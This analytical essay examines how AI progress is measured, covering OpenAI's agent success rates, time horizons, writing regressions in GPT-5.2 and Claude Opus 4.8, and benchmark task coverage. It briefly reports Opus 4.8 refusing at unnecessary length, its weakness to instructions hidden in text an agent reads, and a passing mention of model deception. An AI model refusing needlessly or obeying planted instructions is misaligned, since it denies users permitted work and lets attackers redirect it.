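Benchmark designers choose tasks that can be scored. The tasks employees give to agents are less affected by this selection. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measures success on such tasks. It sorts them by how long a person would need, and an AI classifier looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. Because OpenAI excludes tasks whose outcome remains uncertain, the data still underrepresent work that is hard to check, though they include far messier tasks than a benchmark does.

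In a follow-up report in November, OpenAI measured how often agents finished tasks without human help. On tasks of two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

The type of task matters more than its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The difference is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two ranges of task length in October. Agents usually fail at the second task even though it is programming, so OpenAI's experience doesn't fit a simple division between coding, where AI is strong, and everything else, where it is weak.

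The same differences make the rise since March hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve at either. If 26% of the tasks are easy, the overall success rate is:

0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 10% = 23%

If staff learn what agents are good at, and 72% of the tasks they delegate are now easy, the rate becomes:

0.72 × 60% + 0.28 × 10% = 46%

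Models improved so much on other tests over those months that better choices about what to delegate are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%, though the total alone can't rule that out. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's task mix changed, so better models and better delegation could both have contributed.

A changing mix of tasks can also hide progress. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 60% to 80% on easy tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones, but staff respond by delegating harder work, and the share of easy tasks falls from 60% to 20%. The overall success rate stays at 40%. OpenAI found in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would hold down the overall success rate in this way. Sorting tasks by length removes some of the effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

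Despite these problems, the figures help to explain why people draw opposite conclusions from OpenAI's data. METR's time-horizon formula can turn the two success rates for each month into rough horizons, if 3 hours stands for the shorter range and 6 hours for the longer one:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.0 times |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
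| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months in METR's latest update, but the 80% horizon barely moved. Success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve, and a flatter curve moves the 80% point towards very short tasks. These horizons are calculated from four percentages, and the 80% figures are for tasks much shorter than any in the data. Still, they are close to the 12 minutes that Naam compares with extrapolations of METR's trend and to the adjusted 16 minutes that Faisal cites from the same analysis.

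So OpenAI's agents may be improving quickly on tasks they complete half the time, but slowly in reliability. One possible reason is that some delegated tasks, whatever their length, depend on things the agent lacks, such as knowledge of an undocumented system or of what a colleague really wants. If 15% of tasks were impossible as given, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Far fewer failures on METR's carefully prepared tasks should have such causes.

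The size of Naam's gap also depends on which models he compares. When he matches each company's results with an estimate for the same model, instead of the best model available, the gap is still large, but the factor falls from 133 to 33 for OpenAI and from 177 to 41 for Google.

The November test's requirement that the agent work without help is also strict. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction in a day's work fails the test, but it may still save a person most of the day.

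OpenAI's staff are less impressed by agents' research judgement, which they criticised in interviews for the November report. They also complained about "AI slop" and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage over agents in ideas. As of August, high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote for researchers. This could be because agents plan badly, researchers prefer to do their own planning, or planning takes fewer words than code.

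### A delay that will close, or a growing gap

Todd expects the gaps between domains to close because he can't find any kind of task that isn't improving rapidly, including philosophy, law and research taste. He thinks this is because verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check, only more slowly, and because skills learned on verifiable tasks carry over to the rest. If existing trends continue for four more years, he expects AI to become superhuman at many hard-to-verify tasks. More efficient learning algorithms could bring that forward, perhaps to within a year, and he thinks the search for such algorithms is a verifiable task.

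His explanation doesn't quite support equal rates of progress. If checking an answer takes ten times as long, a model gets a tenth as much practice in the same period unless its developer runs more checks at once or pays for more experts. Developers may well do so as the easy gains in coding run out, but progress would then depend on how much they spend.

Transfer has a similar limit. In the training experiments on smaller models, the gains that carried over were roughly a twelfth to a half of the gains from direct practice. Suppose every two doublings in coding bring one in legal judgement, and nothing else improves it. Six doublings in coding over two years would then bring three in law, and the gap between them would grow eightfold. Unless transfer is complete, the weaker domain also needs direct training to keep up.

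Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe such a widening gap in their November essay, but they also call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. The two sides disagree less about rates of progress than the phrases "just a couple of years behind" and "growing chasm" suggest.

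They disagree more about the implications. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. Todd focuses on when models pass human level at a given task, which can happen soon even if coding keeps pulling ahead. Someone who needs a sound contract has no reason to care that the same model is 256 times better at programming. But the slowest-improving skill matters a great deal for work that needs every skill at once. METR points out that the date when AI can automate AI research probably depends on the last skills to be automated, and its data provide little evidence about which skills those are.

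The current evidence shows how well models perform on different tasks more clearly than how fast they are improving. Models are weaker at designing evaluations than at fixing bugs, and OpenAI's agents succeed less often on real work than METR's results would suggest. Every test of judgement with results over time also shows improvement. But LMCA measures agreement with experts, TasteVal measures computing saved, Harvey LAB counts completed tasks, and METR's evaluation-design task uses verbal labels. Without a common scale, nobody can compare the rates of improvement on these tests with the rate in coding. Todd's list refutes the claim he set out to attack, that AI is improving only at maths and code, but it doesn't show whether other domains are improving as fast.

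Testing whether progress is slower where results are hard to check would take a fixed set of open-ended tasks, each with a measured human time, and experts who grade the work of successive models without knowing which model produced it. The Remote Labor Index, where people judge agents' work on freelance projects, comes closer than most benchmarks. The tasks would have to stay private, since developers tend to train for whatever they can measure. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post from August 2026, explains that such tests are rare because running them on a large scale requires compromises, such as imperfect AI judges. Most people therefore rely on their daily experience with the models, which shows whether an answer is good enough today but is a poor way to measure a doubling time.

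The comparison would also have to run for long enough. After one year, a four-month doubling time gives eightfold growth and a six-month doubling time gives fourfold growth. That twofold difference is about the size of the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single recent model. After two years the difference is fourfold, and results from several models should be enough to detect it. Consistent grading matters more than accurate human times. If expert graders come to expect more from AI as it improves, they will mark later models more harshly and progress will look slower than it is, so they should regrade some old answers each year.

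OpenAI could provide part of the answer much sooner by publishing the success rates it has for different types of research work, for both March and October. Applying the March mix of tasks to the October success rates would show how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from better agents. The rates for each type of work would also show whether agents are improving as fast at work they usually fail as at work they usually finish.

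## Do models that code better get worse at writing and other everyday tasks?

After many releases, users complain that the new version is worse than the old one at writing or some other task, even as its coding scores rise. Most of these complaints are based on one person's memory of the old model and a few answers from the new one. Evidence is more useful when it comes from people who compared two named versions on the same tasks, preferably without knowing which version they were judging.

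### Writing in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it did particularly well on coding, mathematics and professional tasks such as law and accounting. At a town hall for developers, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, from February 2025. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, Altman answered, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

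Blind ratings agree with the users. On Arena (2026), a website for comparing models, people see two answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one before they learn which models wrote them. The votes give each model a rating, which works as in chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

On the creative-writing leaderboard of November 22, 2026, GPT-4.5 ranks 71st, GPT-5 163rd, GPT-5.1 83rd and GPT-5.2 145th, the last two at high reasoning effort. So OpenAI's writing ratings fell with GPT-5, mostly recovered with GPT-5.1 and fell again with GPT-5.2. Ranks don't show how large a drop is, but Arena's leaderboard from March gives a rough idea. The models then in 83rd and 145th place were 62 points apart, enough for the higher one to win about 59% of votes. The November list is longer and probably more tightly packed, which would make the gap smaller.

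The other well-known case is Claude Opus 4.8, which came out on May 28, 2026. Anthropic announced improvements across benchmarks, and Boris Cherny, who created its coding agent Claude Code, reported a SWE-Bench Pro score of 69.2%, up from 64.3% for Opus 4.7. But creative writing got worse. Todd, who sees steady improvement among the best models on Arena, makes an exception for a brief and "much complained-about" regression with Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6 is rated 1,498 and Opus 4.7 is rated 1,489. Opus 4.8 isn't in the top 15, where the lowest rating is 1,482, so it is at least 16 points below Opus 4.6 and 7 below Opus 4.7.

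A 16-point gap means the lower-rated model wins 47.7% of votes instead of half, a far milder decline than the one described in the complaints. The gap is also close to Arena's margin of error. In March, that margin was 9 points for a model with about 5,000 votes, and so about 13 points for the difference between two such models. The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 could therefore be chance, but a second set of votes also shows a drop. In Arena's ratings for hard prompts in English, given in a Reddit post listed by PulseAugur, Opus 4.7 is 15 points below Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.8 is 23 points below Opus 4.6.

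Other testers disagreed. Every, a company that reviews AI tools, gave Opus 4.8 a score of 79.6 on its own writing test, where the previous best was 74.5. Writing involves several skills, so a model can get better at business prose while its stories get duller.

Ratings for everyday chat have changed little. On Arena's general leaderboard, Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a rating of 1,503, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, has 1,502. The newer model hasn't regressed, but people who vote on ordinary conversations show no preference for it, despite nine months of progress in coding.

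### Complaints that blind ratings contradict or can't settle

Gemini 3 Pro ranks 14th for creative writing and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks 61st. But users in *Gemini 3.0 is a major downgrade*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describe the newer model as much worse. One user asked both versions to delete one section of a file and leave another alone. Gemini 2.5 got it right the first time, while Gemini 3 deleted both sections five times in a row.

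Another user in the thread, who writes novels of more than 500,000 tokens with Gemini 3, thinks it is excellent at single answers but stops following instructions by the second or third long output. Arena votes usually follow short exchanges, so this complaint and the blind ratings can both be right.

A thread on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 SOL should be renamed 5.6 SOL drift edition*, is harder to interpret. Several programmers say that GPT-5.6 Sol ignores instructions that GPT-5.5 followed. One participant found GPT-5.4 better at storytelling than GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the same family as Sol, because Terra lost track of objects and what each character should know. Another thinks Terra is at least twice as good as GPT-5.5. Nobody reports a blind comparison, and the one person who describes a procedure for repeating tests ran each scenario only twice. The thread shows that some people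 had a bad experience but doesn't establish that the model got worse.

### Running a business and predicting the news

Andon Labs measured a clearer regression on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine and tries to make as much money as possible. According to its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices about twice as high. It often left the machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

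Part of the problem was that Andon Labs had run Opus 4.8 at maximum reasoning effort, where it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. A model can only process a limited amount of text at once, and when it reaches the limit, the harness replaces the earlier text with a summary. This happened more than twice as often for Opus 4.8 as for Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 lost information as a result. At high effort, it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

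A plausible cause of the remaining gap is that Opus 4.8 is weaker against hostile agents. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, Anthropic described it as somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, including attacks that hide instructions in the text an agent reads. A post on Backlist, a site that collects social-media posts, connects this weakness with the Vending-Bench result, although the weakness can't explain why a vending machine would be empty.

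FutureSim tests something further from code. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, replayed the news from January to March 2026, one day at a time, to models whose training data ended earlier. The agents had to predict 330 events. They could search news articles published up to the simulated date, learned the outcomes of some questions along the way, and could revise their forecasts of the rest. For each question, an agent named up to five possible outcomes and gave each a probability. The score is:

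score = 1 − the sum over outcomes of (probability given − 1 if it happened, otherwise 0)²

Suppose an agent assigns a 60% probability to the outcome that happens and 20% to another. Its score is 1 − (0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.8. If it assigns 60% to a wrong outcome and 0% to the right one, its score is 1 − (0.6² + 1²) = −0.36. An agent that makes no prediction scores 0, so a negative average is worse than making no predictions.

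GPT-5.5 did best, with its top prediction correct for 25% of the questions. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had a negative score. Z.ai then released GLM-5.2, with large gains in coding. According to Z.ai's own figures, as listed by CodingFleet, its score rose from 58.4% to 62.1% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 18.0% to 46.2% on DeepSWE. But GLM-5.2 was no better than GLM-5.1 on FutureSim, according to a post by a member of the FutureSim team that Backlist copied.

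This is the closest thing to a direct test of two consecutive versions on both coding and a task unlike coding, but the evidence is thin. GLM-5.2 isn't among the models in the published paper, so the result rests on a short post. The test could also have missed a small improvement, since at 15% accuracy, for example, a score on 330 questions has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The harness also mattered a great deal. GLM-5.1 revised its forecasts less often than any other model tested, and it improved over the simulated months only when Goel and colleagues added their own prompts and memory tools. The post reports a lack of progress, not a decline, so it is evidence against the claim that models improve at everything together, but it isn't evidence that they get worse at other tasks.

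### A newer general model that was worse at code

Conversely, a model might get worse at coding when its developers focus on other tasks. *Notes on GPT 5.x Model Regressions*, a post on the blog Tao of Mac, describes an informal test of GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model specialised for code. The blogger had noticed GPT-5.5 changing code that it should have left alone, so he gave both models identical copies of a project and asked them to find and fix logic errors and poor design. He repeated the test five times and judged the older model's fixes more complete every time.

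If the two models were equally good, one of them would win all five by luck about one time in sixteen. That would be suggestive in a blind test, but the judge knew which model was which, already suspected GPT-5.5, and tested only one project. He thinks OpenAI tuned the newer models for a broader range of work at the expense of code analysis, which is the reverse of the usual complaint. He now uses the old model to check the new one's work.

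### The same model in a worse product

In March and April 2026, many Claude Code users complained that Claude had become worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* quotes a senior director at the chip company AMD, who wrote that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". Some suspected that Anthropic had secretly weakened the model to save computing power. Anthropic denied this and pointed to a post from early March explaining that users could change how much effort the model put in. Axios also suggested that users may have become used to what once impressed them and started to notice the flaws.

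The users were right that quality had dropped. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, the company traced the complaints to three changes in the software around its models:

| In effect (2026) | What Anthropic changed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Lowered the default effort from high to medium, to shorten waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent, and most kept the default |
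| March 26 to April 10 | Deleted old reasoning when someone returned to a session after an hour | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things |
| April 16 to April 20 | Told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in its final reply | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

At least one of these faults was in effect on about 41 of the 47 days. They affected different people at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Programmers who used the models directly, without Claude Code or related products, were unaffected. Anyone who benchmarked the models directly in early April would have correctly found nothing wrong with them, but might have wrongly concluded that the complaints were imaginary.

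Anthropic's own tests didn't at first reproduce the problems either. Two unrelated experiments hid the memory bug from staff, and it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Such sessions can be common. Willison (2026), a programmer commenting on the postmortem, had 11 of them open and estimated that he prompted more in old sessions than in new ones. The length limit passed several weeks of testing, and Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic had measured that the effort setting slightly lowered intelligence, but judged the time saved to be worth it.

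Other parts of an AI service can change while the model's name stays the same. *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese investigation of Opus 4.8, lists several that could: the default settings, the handling of long conversations, the servers, and the rules that pass a request to a different model. It rejects the idea that Anthropic replaced the model under an unchanged identifier, because that contradicts the company's official information, but accepts that the service users received could have got worse.

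Tone can have a similar effect without any loss of ability. Anthropic reports in its system card that Opus 4.8 tends to refuse requests at unnecessary length. It also calls Opus 4.7 "quite verbose", a habit that helps it on hard problems. Someone who wants a short, friendly answer may reasonably prefer the older model, but that preference isn't evidence that the new one reasons or writes worse.

### How to test whether a version got worse

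A fair test starts by keeping everything except the model the same. The tester calls two exact versions directly, with the same system prompt and tools, and with effort settings that cost about the same. A complaint about an app has to be tested with the app included, which requires records of its old answers because the old software may no longer exist.

The prompts should come from the work that led to the complaint. A novelist, for example, needs to test long conversations, because one-page stories would miss the problem the Gemini user described. Both versions answer each prompt, and a judge picks the better answer, with the names removed and the order randomized.

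Judges often prefer longer answers, and headings or bullet points can also sway them. It helps to ask for a set length and to strip out formatting that the task doesn't need. With enough comparisons, one can also correct for length statistically by estimating how preference changes with the difference in length, then calculating what it would be if both answers were equally long.

The number of comparisons depends on how small a decline the test should be able to find. If p is the true share of comparisons that the new version wins, the number needed is roughly:

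n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² / (0.5 − p)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a true preference of 45%, the numerator is (0.98 + 0.418)², or about 1.95. Dividing that by 0.05² gives about 780.

| New version's true win rate | Rating gap | Comparisons needed |
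|---|---|---|
| 30% | 147 points | about 50 |
| 40% | 70 points | about 190 |
| 45% | 35 points | about 780 |
| 48% | 14 points | about 4,900 |

At two minutes each, 780 comparisons take 26 hours. They need to use different prompts, because ten answers to the same prompt provide less information than one answer to each of ten prompts. Detecting the 16-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 would take about 3,700 comparisons. No individual could have established a decline that small from experience, however confident they felt. Someone whose own work suffered much more than average could have established that larger drop, which a few dozen blind comparisons are enough to find.

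### How often it happens, and whether coding is to blame

The famous cases are a poor guide to how common regressions are, because people are more likely to post about a version that got worse than one that improved. Arena's creative-writing leaderboard allows a rough count because it ranks old and new versions on the same date. The table leaves out versions whose rank isn't visible, including most from 2026.

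| Versions, oldest first | Creative-writing ranks | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5.5 | 74, 57, 27, 7, 11, below 15, 3 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024), 3.5 (October 2024), 3.7, 4, 4.5 | 241, 165, 157, 141, 37 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (001), 1.5 Pro (002), 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | 219, 179, 61, 14 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4.5, 5, 5.1, 5.2 | 71, 163, 83, 145 | 2 of 3 |
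| GLM-4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 5 | 162, 115, 110, 54 | 0 of 3 |
| Grok 2, 3, 4, 4.1 | 226, 119, 123, 80 | 1 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V3, V3 (March 2025), V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp, V3.2 | 190, 135, 140, 107, 102, 117 | 2 of 5 |

The newer version ranks lower in 7 of the 27 steps. Three of those drops are only four or five places and could be chance. The strongest cases are GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, followed by Opus 4.8, where votes on two kinds of prompt both show a drop. By this count, writing gets clearly worse in perhaps one release in nine and improves in more than two thirds.

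The Opus drop was short. Anthropic's more expensive Claude Fable 5, now at 1,501, was out less than two weeks after Opus 4.8, by the time Andon Labs published *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) on June 9. Opus itself had recovered by October 13 at the latest. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that Opus 5.5, now at 1,518 for creative writing, was added to a separate search leaderboard that day. It is less clear how long OpenAI's drop lasted. Altman promised that later GPT-5 versions would write much better than GPT-4.5, but in November 2026 no OpenAI model was in the top 15.

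Nobody has shown that training on code caused any of these drops. Altman's explanation comes closest, but he said OpenAI spent its effort elsewhere, not that training on code damaged a skill the model already had. The remedy would differ too, since a neglected skill needs only more attention. GPT-4.5 was also OpenAI's largest chat model when it came out, so size may account for some of its lead. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the model's behaviour as well as its coding, and Andon Labs found it less deceptive than its predecessors. Any of those changes could have affected its stories.

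Training a model on one skill can make it worse at another. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, training a small model on maths after chat lowered its scores on open-ended requests. Specialising heavily in coding may also weaken writing. Qwen3-Coder-480B, which was built for programming, ranks 173rd for creative writing, 19 places below a general Qwen3 model half its size. But Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest score in Cognition's comparison on FrontierCode 2.0, ranks third for creative writing, so a model can be among the best at both.

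## How much of what users ask for do evaluation suites test?

A developer can easily miss a decline in a model's writing if the evaluation suite contains few writing tasks. How much a suite can miss depends on its task coverage, the share of users' tasks that it represents. Coverage is hard to measure because it requires data on both what people ask for and what the benchmarks contain, sorted into the same categories.

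### What people ask for

In July 2025, practical guidance made up 29% of messages from personal ChatGPT accounts, seeking information 24% and writing 24%, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the United Nations University's summary of OpenAI's research. Only 4.2% of messages were about computer programming. About two thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text the user had supplied, so a benchmark made up of requests for new stories would represent a minority of them. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that about 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Among work messages, writing was the most common use, at 40%.

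Guidance, writing and information were still the most common uses in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The fastest-growing use was making, analysing and finding images and other media, which had reached 7.8% of messages.

These figures leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says they probably understate business and technical use as a result, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that technical work is moving from ChatGPT to Codex. Coding could therefore shrink as a share of ChatGPT messages even while OpenAI's customers do more of it.

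People use Anthropic's Claude for much more than coding. In a report from March, Anthropic (2026) matched conversations from one week in February to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. Computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. In June, Anthropic instead sorted conversations by what Claude produced. About a third ended in something conversational, such as an explanation or advice. About another third ended in a written document, and about a sixth in code or other technical work.

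| Product | What the study counted | Coding | Writing | Advice and information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts, 2025 | Messages, by topic | 4% | 24% | 53% |
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | Conversations, by O*NET task | 35% | – | – |
| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Conversations, by output | about 17% | about 33% | about 33% |
| Anthropic's API, 2025 | Traffic, by task | 44% | – | – |

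The two figures for Claude's chat products are compatible because the output of a coding task can be an explanation, as when a user asks why a program crashes. The June figures also leave out Claude Code, where much of the programming now happens.

The differences between companies come partly from their customers. About 30% of the Claude users who answered Anthropic's survey work in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers. Use also differs on the API, or programming interface, because it lets other software call the model and businesses use it to run the same job many times. In 2025, eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* put coding at 44% of API traffic and 36% of use on Claude.ai, and reported that companies automated nearly eight in ten of their interactions.

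How requests are counted also matters. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small calls to the API, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. Asking an agent to fix a bug may therefore add dozens of calls to the data, compared with one conversation for a recipe request on the chat site.

Outsiders can't easily check how much of real use evaluation suites cover. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few companies hold most of the data on real use, and that the public datasets skew towards casual conversations. Anyone estimating task coverage has to work largely with categories the developers chose.

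### What the benchmarks contain

Coding takes up a large part of many evaluation suites. The page for Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists nine of the company's leaderboards for agents, and five concern software projects. Two of those five are versions of SWE-Bench Pro, and the other three cover tidying up code, writing tests, and answering questions about a codebase. The remaining four leaderboards cover drug discovery, tool use, working with a person, and freelance projects. None of the nine is mainly about writing or everyday advice.

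Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They had GPT-5 read task instructions and match each task to job families (such as legal work or management) and skills (such as getting information). Since many tasks in a benchmark are alike, they sampled each large benchmark in small batches until new batches added few new categories, which left 10,288 tasks. Two people checked 90 of the results and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

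The team defines coverage as the share of categories that at least one task belongs to. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families, of 23 | Skills, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 3 | 7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 4 | 12 |
| TheAgentCompany (a simulated software company) | 175 | 7 | 23 |
| WebArena | 812 | 9 | 18 |
| GDPval (documents from 44 occupations) | 220 | 11 | 24 |
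| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 13 | 35 |

The number of tasks in an evaluation suite is a poor guide to its breadth. GDPval's public set has less than a tenth as many tasks as SWE-bench but covers more than three times as many job families and skills.

This measure of coverage can also greatly overstate how well a field is tested, because a whole job family counts as covered if the benchmarks include just one of its tasks. Legal work counts as covered, although it supplies only 0.3% of the benchmark examples. Management supplies 1.4%, and architecture and engineering 0.7%. Wang and colleagues had a model classify the tasks of each occupation and found that 88% of management tasks, 70% of legal tasks and 71% of architecture and engineering tasks were digital, so physical work doesn't fully explain the lack of tests in these fields.

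Most benchmark effort goes to computer and mathematical work, which Wang and colleagues say accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Anthropic's figure is 4%, and coding is heavily over-represented by either measure. The benchmarks concentrate on skills for getting information and working with computers, and largely omit skills for dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers choose tasks because they are easy to describe in writing and easy to check.

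The study compares benchmarks with employment, though, and people don't bring every part of their jobs to an AI model. A suite with a lot of coding looks reasonable for Anthropic's API traffic but badly skewed for ChatGPT's personal accounts. All 43 benchmarks are for agents, so the study doesn't count blind comparisons of chat answers, such as Arena's, which cover writing and conversation better.

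*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) started from 287 occupations that involve computers instead of from existing benchmarks. It identified the skills those occupations share and assembled tasks for each skill. It adopted tasks from TheAgentCompany for data analysis and engineering, but had to create new ones for writing and design. By its count, the tasks cover between 70% and 95% of employment, depending on the skill. The figures can be this high because the categories are broad. One data-analysis task represents the data analysis done by accountants, biologists and marketers, who may face very different difficulties.

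### Why the weights matter

Counting categories treats each of them as equally important. An alternative is to weight each type of task by how much people use it:

weighted score = sum of (share of use × score) over all types of task

In an invented example, an old model scores 60 on coding, 70 on writing and 70 on advice, and a new one scores 80, 65 and 70. If coding makes up 70% of use and writing and advice 15% each, the old model's weighted score is 63 and the new one's is 76.25, a gain of 13.25 points. If coding makes up 5% of use, writing 50% and advice 45%, the old model scores 69.5 and the new one 68, a loss of 1.5 points.

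The usage studies supply more realistic weights. The two middle rows of this table use the shares for ChatGPT and for Claude's chat products, scaled so that the three types add up to 100% and with information counted as advice:

| Weights | Coding | Writing | Advice | Change from old model to new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy coding use | 70% | 15% | 15% | +13.25 |
| Claude chat and Cowork | 20% | 40% | 40% | +2.0 |
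| ChatGPT, personal accounts | 5% | 30% | 65% | −0.5 |
| Heavy writing use | 5% | 50% | 45% | −1.5 |

Nothing about the models differs between the rows. In this example, the new model comes out ahead whenever the share of coding is more than a quarter of the share of writing, since it gains 20 points on one and loses 5 on the other. A programmer who calls it a big step forward and a novelist who wants the old version back may both be describing it accurately. (The sum treats a point of coding as equal to a point of writing.)

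Low coverage leaves a different problem, because no weighting can make up for a missing score. If a suite tests a share C of what people do, then:

overall change = C × change on tested tasks + (1 − C) × change on untested tasks

Suppose a suite tests only coding and shows a gain of 20 points, while performance on everything else could have changed by up to 10 points in either direction. If coding is 35% of use, the overall change is between +0.5 and +13.5 points, so the new model is better overall even in the worst case. If coding is 4% of use, the range is −8.8 to +10.4 points, and the suite can't show whether the model improved overall.

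### Requests, time, money or harm

Developers can easily count requests, but requests vary widely in size. Anthropic found that a typical work conversation about building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while one that ends in an explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. The app conversation therefore uses more than 15 times as many tokens as the explanation.

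Requests also reflect what people already believe a model can do. Managers make up 23% of Anthropic's survey respondents, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions. Many respondents say AI lacks management skills and judgement. If weights come from current use, work that models do badly will get a low weight. Nobody will then have much reason to test it, and a developer could leave it unimproved without lowering the average score.

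Weighting requests by time saved can change whether a new model counts as better or worse. Suppose a successful coding request saves the heavy writing user in the example 60 minutes, a writing request 10 and a request for advice 2. Multiplying these savings by the number of requests of each type gives weights of about 34% for coding, 56% for writing and 10% for advice. The new model then gains about 4 points instead of losing 1.5. But time savings are hard to measure, because that requires knowing how long the task would have taken without AI and how long the user spent checking the result.

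An employer would naturally weight tasks by wages. Marketing managers earn about $80 an hour and editors $37, so an hour of marketing work would count for more than two hours of editing. This weighting would also leave out personal use, which makes up most of what people do with ChatGPT.

Weighting requests by potential harm would favour some rare ones, since a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a dull birthday poem. It would also call for a different score, because going from 98% to 99% correct adds only one point to an average but halves the number of errors.

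These weights can diverge even within one profession. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and an estimated 27.6% of their time. A suite weighted by sessions would therefore put data analysis first, even though the scientists surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results.

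I doubt that any single set of weights would suit everyone, and there is no need for one. If a developer publishes separate scores for coding, writing, advice and so on, each customer can weight them by how much they use the model for each task.

### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known attempt to test a wider range of work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 220 of which are public. Other experts compare a model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

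In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, beating or tying with an expert 47.6% of the time. GPT-5 came second at 38.8%, and the older GPT-4o scored 12.4%. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* describes these figures as wins only, but they include ties. In updated results from 2026, the best model won or tied about 74% of the time.

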